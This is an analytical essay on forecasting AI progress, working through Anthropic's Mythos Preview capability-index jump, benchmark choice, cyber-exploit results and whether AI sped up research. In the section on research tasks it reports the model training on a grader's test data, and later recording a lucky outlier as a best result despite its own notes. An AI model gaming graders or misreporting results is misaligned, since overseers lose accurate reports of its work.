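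Revenue is a useful indicator because customers spend their own money, so a model that does well only on tests shouldn't earn much for long. It lags because firms have to try a product, negotiate and wait for the next budget. It also depends on prices, competition, marketing and the supply of computing power. If a company halves its price and customers use three times as much, revenue grows by only 50%. OpenAI reported $2,400 of daily coding-agent use for its median researcher, but that figure values internal use at list prices. It would change with the price list, and no customer decided that the work was worth the money.

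Revenue can rise before capability does. Customers may sign contracts because they expect better models, and the company can use the money to buy more computing power. In that case, revenue growth is a reason to expect progress, but the forecaster shouldn't also count it as confirmation that progress has occurred.

Adoption, the share of firms or workers that use AI, is usually the slowest of the four indicators, since training, regulation and habit can delay it by years. It is also hard to measure. Surveys typically count a firm where one employee summarizes emails with AI the same as a firm that has automated a department, and small changes in a question's wording can change the results. Adoption could keep rising for years after models stop improving, as more people discover the existing ones, so a rising share is almost no evidence that capability is still growing. However, if adoption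 stays low while benchmark scores rise, that is some evidence that the scores exaggerate the models' usefulness.

A constant lag doesn't distort an indicator's growth rate unless the pace of progress changes. If capability doubles every four months and an indicator follows six months behind, the indicator also doubles every four months but stays one and a half doublings below current capability. If progress had accelerated in April, this indicator would still show the old rate in September, and a forecaster could mistake the delay for evidence against the acceleration. OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents complete real research tasks are useful partly because they measure real work with little of this lag.

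### When indicators disagree

With this many reasons to doubt each indicator, a forecaster can always explain away the one that doesn't fit. If revenue grows slowly, it lags. If it grows quickly, it confirms the forecast. To prevent this, the forecaster can adopt a rule before the results arrive:

1. For each indicator, write down which readings would support the forecast, which would count against it, and how long the lag is. An indicator with a lag of a year has no say about a jump last month, in either direction.
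2. Decide how much weight each indicator gets, according to how closely it matches the forecast's target and how far its errors are independent of the others'.
3. When two indicators disagree, look equally hard for faults in both.
4. Discard or discount a result only for a reason that would have applied had it pointed the other way.
5. If no such reason turns up, keep both and publish the forecast that each implies.

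Zhu's study is a good model for the first step. Before the analysis, he predicted that adjusting for release date would lower the first factor's share by at least 15 points. It fell by 14.9, and he reported the prediction as failed. Two other reasonable versions of the calculation gave drops of 24.1 and 16.5, and he could have presented either as the main result.

The fourth step is the hardest to follow because people rarely question evidence that supports what they already expect. Suppose a forecaster who expects fast progress rejects a survey of developers because self-reports are unreliable. If the forecaster would have accepted the survey had the developers reported a threefold speed-up, it should stay in the comparison.

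The fifth step rules out averaging the results, which is a common compromise. Suppose horizons double every four months on a benchmark and every eight months in a company's records of real work. Going from 12 hours to a work month would then take about 15 months by the first estimate and 30 by the second. If the standard errors are 3 and 4 months, the usual average, weighted by precision, is 20.4 months with a standard error of 2.4. Its 95% interval runs from about 16 to 25 months, which excludes both original estimates. This method is valid only if both indicators measure the same thing and differ only by chance, which is very unlikely when the gap is three standard errors.

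If the forecaster has to give a single distribution, a mixture represents the uncertainty more accurately. With equal weights, it has the same two peaks, at 15 and 30 months, and a standard deviation of about 8 months instead of 2.4. The wider spread reflects the unresolved disagreement, and new evidence can move weight from one peak to the other.

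## A worked case: Claude Mythos Preview and the capability trend

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it kept from general release largely because of the model's skill at hacking. The company also reported that the model scored above the straight-line trend of its earlier models on the AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Some readers concluded that AI progress had sped up several times over. Their conclusion depends on one model's score on one company's index, so most of the checks described so far apply to it.

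### Why Anthropic tracks its own trend

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by fitting about two years of progress into one. Anthropic worries about a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, and wants the threshold to trigger early in such a loop.

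Anthropic used to rule out the possibility that a model was speeding up research by testing it on a set of automated research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could hardly speed up research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that recent models do too well on these tasks for the results to rule this out. Anthropic therefore began tracking overall progress with the AECI. It infers from a straight trend that AI is not speeding up research, and it investigates the cause if the trend bends. But the trend could also stay straight if AI were speeding up research while something else, such as slower growth in computing power, held progress back.

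To build the AECI, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added its own data. The fit covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few benchmarks and models connect the public and internal data, so comparisons with other companies' models are shaky because they depend on a handful of results. Comparisons among Anthropic's own models should be less affected, since those models presumably share many internal benchmarks.

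For the trend, Anthropic uses each model's best configuration (its thinking and effort settings) and ignores any model that did not beat all its predecessors. Selecting the highest scores in this way biases the result upwards, and the bias grows if newer models have more settings to choose from.

### A bend with three slopes

Anthropic fitted two straight lines to the trend and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this three times, using each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the chart, lists the results:

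| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

With a threshold at a factor of two, the choice of breakpoint decides whether the acceleration falls just short of it, matches it or far exceeds it. (None of the ratios would cross the threshold alone, because they include speed-ups from every cause.)

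The choice of breakpoint hardly affects the earlier slope but does change the later one, which in the last row is based on two models that came out 61 days apart. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay that takes the jump seriously, reads scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview off Anthropic's chart. A gain of 8 points in 61 days is 48 points a year, or three times the old rate. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the gain would have been 32 points a year, or twice the old rate. Staff had been using an early version since 24 February, so the announcement date depended partly on Anthropic's release decisions as well as on its research.

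The chart shows a gain of about 8 points, but the published slope of 67.4 points a year implies 11, so the chart reading could be off, according to the essay. The reading is probably right. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line that rises by 13.6 points a year, or 2.3 points in two months. If Opus 4.6 was on that line, the gain was 8.1 points. Either the slope of 67.4 is too high or Anthropic's figures changed between the two publications. The "eight months" in the essay's title comes from multiplying the published ratio of 4.28 by two months, which gives 8.6 months. A gain of 8 points is worth six or seven months of earlier progress.

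### What the error bars leave out

Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and drew error bars around the middle 95% of the scores. Mythos Preview's bars are "quite large", in Anthropic's words, because most of the benchmarks are too easy for it. As in the earlier example of a model with near-perfect scores, few of the results are much use for estimating how capable it is.

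Even these bars are probably too narrow because, as with the jackknife, the refits overlap. For a plain average of independent benchmarks, keeping a random share f of them gives a variance of

(1 − f)/f × the usual sampling variance

With f = 0.8, the factor is a quarter, so the refits spread only half as widely as the usual standard error. This is a rough guide because the AECI isn't a plain average, but an interval that allowed for a new set of similar benchmarks might be twice as wide. Random subsets also almost never leave out an entire family of related benchmarks.

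In a separate check, Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also ran a walk-forward test to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it arrives. The system card gives no numbers for either check. It mentions the "relative stability" of the slope ratio when describing them, but concludes that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. Both can be true if the bend always appears but its size changes. However, the size determines whether a threshold defined as a doubling is met, and Anthropic could have published the slope ratio with each family removed without revealing the contents of the internal benchmarks.

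Anthropic considers its choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty. It used the benchmarks it regularly tracks, and acknowledges that another reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

The system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, includes an example. For that launch, Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25. Mythos Preview scores 158.3 on the smaller set, almost three points below its score of about 161 on the original chart. At the old rate, that is more than two months of progress. But Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview, also scores lower on the smaller set. The gap between the two models is 4.2 points there, compared with about 4.5 points in the original data, as implied by their reported distances from the old trend line. Changing the benchmarks therefore lowered both scores a lot but barely changed the gap between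 them. This is the best published evidence that the jump doesn't come from a few unusual benchmarks, although the two sets probably overlap.

### The jump on other measures

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the AECI jump into METR's time horizon and gets 2.86 doublings since Opus 4.6, which would raise the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 87. METR's suite couldn't measure a horizon that long, but its 80% horizons for Opus 4.6 and an early version of Mythos Preview are 1.4 doublings apart, about half as many. An increase of 1.4 doublings was still well above METR's trend, as the comparison with Barry's prediction showed.

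The author also calculates what would happen if the faster pace continued. A threefold speed-up, roughly the middle of Anthropic's range, would shorten the doubling time from three months to one. The horizon would then exceed 11,000 hours, or more than five working years, by the end of 2026. The author doesn't think this is likely and considers Mythos Preview a probable outlier. He or she also warns that all the numbers are extremely uncertain.

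*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Ramez Naam used a Claude model to convert Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's public scale, and the jump looked smaller on that scale. The essay's author had not verified the conversion and noticed that the score for one older model, Claude 3 Opus, didn't match the published one. Any such conversion is doubtful because so few results link the public and internal data.

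Progress across the whole industry can be checked without a conversion. The public scale sets GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists an OpenAI model from March 2026 at 160, and by mid-November the best score was 173. Leading models therefore gained about 10 points in the seven months to March, before Mythos Preview, and 13 in the eight months after, or roughly 17 and 19 points a year. Three scores are too few to rule out a modest speed-up, but the change in rate is far from a tripling.

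Scores on the public scale also suggest that some of Anthropic's jump was catching up. Opus 4.6 scored 156, four points less than the OpenAI model released a month later. The AECI trend includes only Anthropic's own models, so it would bend upwards even if Anthropic were only closing a gap with a competitor.

### Hacking, or everything?

The jump may also have been concentrated in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *are mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes between finding weaknesses in software and exploiting them, meaning turning a known weakness into a working attack. Anthropic's tests of the three models without safeguards show why the distinction matters:

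| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECI, 11 evaluations | 154.1 | 155.5 | 158.3 |
| CyberGym: reproducing a described weakness | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| ExploitBench: attack capabilities achieved, out of 16 | 3.66 | 5.45 | 9.90 |
| Firefox: complete working exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

Mythos Preview was only slightly better at reproducing weaknesses but far better at exploiting them. A general jump in capability would produce this pattern on any test with a steep S-curve, even though the jump looks narrow. Percentages near zero are misleading on such a curve, and log-odds, the logarithm of successes divided by failures, correct for this. On the Firefox test, log-odds rose by 2.1 from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, while AECI rose by 1.4 points. From Opus 4.8 to Mythos Preview, log-odds rose by 3.2 and AECI by 2.8 points. Per AECI point, the ability to exploit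 Firefox therefore rose no faster from Opus 4.8 to Mythos Preview than between the two Opus models. The comparison is rough because one of the success rates, 1.2%, represents only three successes in 250 attempts.

Almost every successful attack by Mythos Preview in the Firefox test used the same two bugs, so Anthropic ran a leave-out check by repeating the test without them. Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Overall, it could exploit four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

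The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack called "The Last Ones". *How good is Mythos?* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step in at least one of ten attempts. Being first on this measure is weak evidence of a large improvement, because a model that succeeds on just 7% of attempts has about an even chance of finishing at least once in ten. A small improvement could therefore be enough to make a model the first to finish. In external testing, Mythos Preview also failed to complete another simulated attack, on an industrial control environment, and found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox.

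Results on Anthropic's older research tasks are evidence that the jump in capability was not limited to hacking. The tasks include speeding up code, forecasting time series and training a simulated four-legged robot. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, results improved on three of the six tasks that Anthropic reports and worsened on the other three. With the standard scaffold, Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 in all six. But Opus 4.6 with an experimental scaffold sped up the code 427-fold, compared with 399-fold for Mythos Preview with the standard one, so on this task changing the software around the model helped as much as changing the model. Mythos Preview also cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen on these tasks before, one of which was to find the grader's test data in the forecasting task and train on them. Anthropic excluded such runs and had people check the best scores.

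Refitting the AECI without any security benchmarks would test the idea directly. If security benchmarks were among the families Anthropic removed, Anthropic already has the result.

### Did AI cause it?

Suppose the bend is real. Anthropic's threshold still requires AI to be the cause, and the company gives four reasons to think it wasn't.

Anthropic's most direct evidence is that human researchers made the advances behind the model. It interviewed the people involved, who said they had no significant help from the AI models of the time. If that's accurate, it nearly settles the matter. But Anthropic considers the details too sensitive to publish and has shared more detail only with external reviewers. People may also misjudge how much a tool contributed to their work, and the claim covers only "the gains we can identify".

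Anthropic also points out that any help from AI in building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, so the bend in the slope can't show how much Mythos Preview itself speeds up research. This is correct, but it isn't evidence that AI played a small part in building Mythos Preview. The AECI therefore has a weakness as a warning system, because it can detect a model's effect on research only after that model has helped to build the next ones.

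In an Anthropic staff survey, technical employees estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI (the geometric mean of widely varying answers). Anthropic argues that overall progress less than doubled, because research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale. It estimates that doubling progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one reported.

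That estimate does most of the work. Assume a simple relationship in which

speed-up in progress = (gain in productivity)ᵉ

If doubling the rate of progress needs a 40-fold gain in productivity, the exponent e is 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only 30%. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a fourfold gain would speed up progress by about 75%. Under the same formula, his estimate implies that e is about 0.4 and that a doubling needs only a 5.6-fold gain. The fourfold gain among staff is therefore short of the threshold by a factor of ten with the first exponent and by a factor of 1.4 with the second.

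The fourfold figure is itself doubtful. It comes from an informal Slack poll of 130 volunteers, who chose from fixed options after seeing an example of a 1.25-fold gain. On a straightforward reading, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the figure means that Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI systems and having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they actually work. The post says that a gain that large would be reason to expect powerful AI much sooner. A lower productivity gain supports Anthropic's conclusion, while a higher exponent undermines it.

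Anthropic reports that when staff investigated early claims of major discoveries by Mythos Preview, they found the model's contributions were smaller than claimed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. This shows that enthusiastic first reports exaggerate, but Anthropic acknowledges a selection effect. It followed up only the impressive claims, which were unlikely to understate the model's contribution, and many small contributions could add up without anyone reporting them.

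Anthropic judged the threshold uncrossed mainly because, in daily use, the model didn't seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In one example, Mythos Preview finished optimizing some code, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded an outlier of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, even though its own notes listed a stable median of about 7.58. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

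These arguments make it unlikely that AI had doubled the pace of progress before April 2026. They are much weaker evidence about the period after that, when Anthropic's researchers could use Mythos Preview.

### What later models showed

Anthropic placed Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, about 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the error bars, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. Most of Opus 4.7's development probably took place before Mythos Preview was available to help, so the smaller gap doesn't show that this help made no difference.

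Neither Opus 4.7 nor Opus 4.8 affected the slope ratio, because Anthropic counts only models that beat all earlier ones. Under this rule, once one model scores very high, later models on the old trend line can't lower the ratio, however many appear. A second trend line through the Opus models alone would show whether ordinary progress had changed.

These models did not show whether the trend had become steeper or had just taken a single step up. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* mentions leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models, larger than Opus. A one-time increase in size would raise the score once, and progress would then continue at the old rate. Fitting two straight lines can't distinguish a step from a steeper slope when Mythos Preview is the last point.

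The summer's results favored a one-time step. *Claude Opus 5*, a review of that model's system card, gives AECI scores of about 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 162.1 for Opus 5. Fable 5, from June, is the general-release version of Mythos 5, and Anthropic describes the two as one model with different safeguards. Opus 5 followed on 24 July, three and a half months after Mythos Preview. It scored about one point above Mythos Preview's original 161, a gain of 4 points a year, or 3.8 points above the 158.3 from the smaller set, a gain of 13 points a year. On either figure, the fourfold pace had not continued. Opus 5 was nevertheless the first Opus model on the higher line that Mythos Preview had started, according to the review.

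Anthropic's transparency page (2026) lists scores of 169.12 for Opus 5.5 and 167.93 for the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 on its "capability index", presumably the AECI. Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, 60 days after Opus 5, and scored 7 points higher. That gain is nearly as large as the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which took about the same time.

The growth rate for the whole period depends on where the calculation starts. The last column compares each result with the old rate, which Anthropic has put at 13.6 to 15.7 points a year:

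| Starting point | Score | Points a year up to Opus 5.5 | Multiple of the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, 5 February | about 153 | 26 | 1.6–1.9 |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April, smaller set | 158.3 | 24 | 1.5–1.7 |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April, original chart | about 161 | 18 | 1.1–1.3 |

The calculation assumes that the scale has not changed since spring. Anthropic may have added harder benchmarks or recalibrated the index, and the small-set result shows that such changes can shift the index by three points. If the scale is unchanged, every version of the calculation shows some acceleration, but by less than a factor of two. METR's November range, 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, overlaps with most of the table.

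Anthropic's own conclusions have barely changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the model's ability to speed up internal AI research as in line with current trends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". That statement is compatible with the table, but it would also be true if AI had sped up progress by 1.9 times, or if other causes had sped it up by three times.

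One more model is unlikely to settle how fast the trend is rising. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days after Opus 5.5. By then, the index should have reached about 171 at the old rate, or about 172.5 at 26 points a year. That 1.5-point difference is about half the change in Mythos Preview's score when Anthropic switched to a smaller set of benchmarks.
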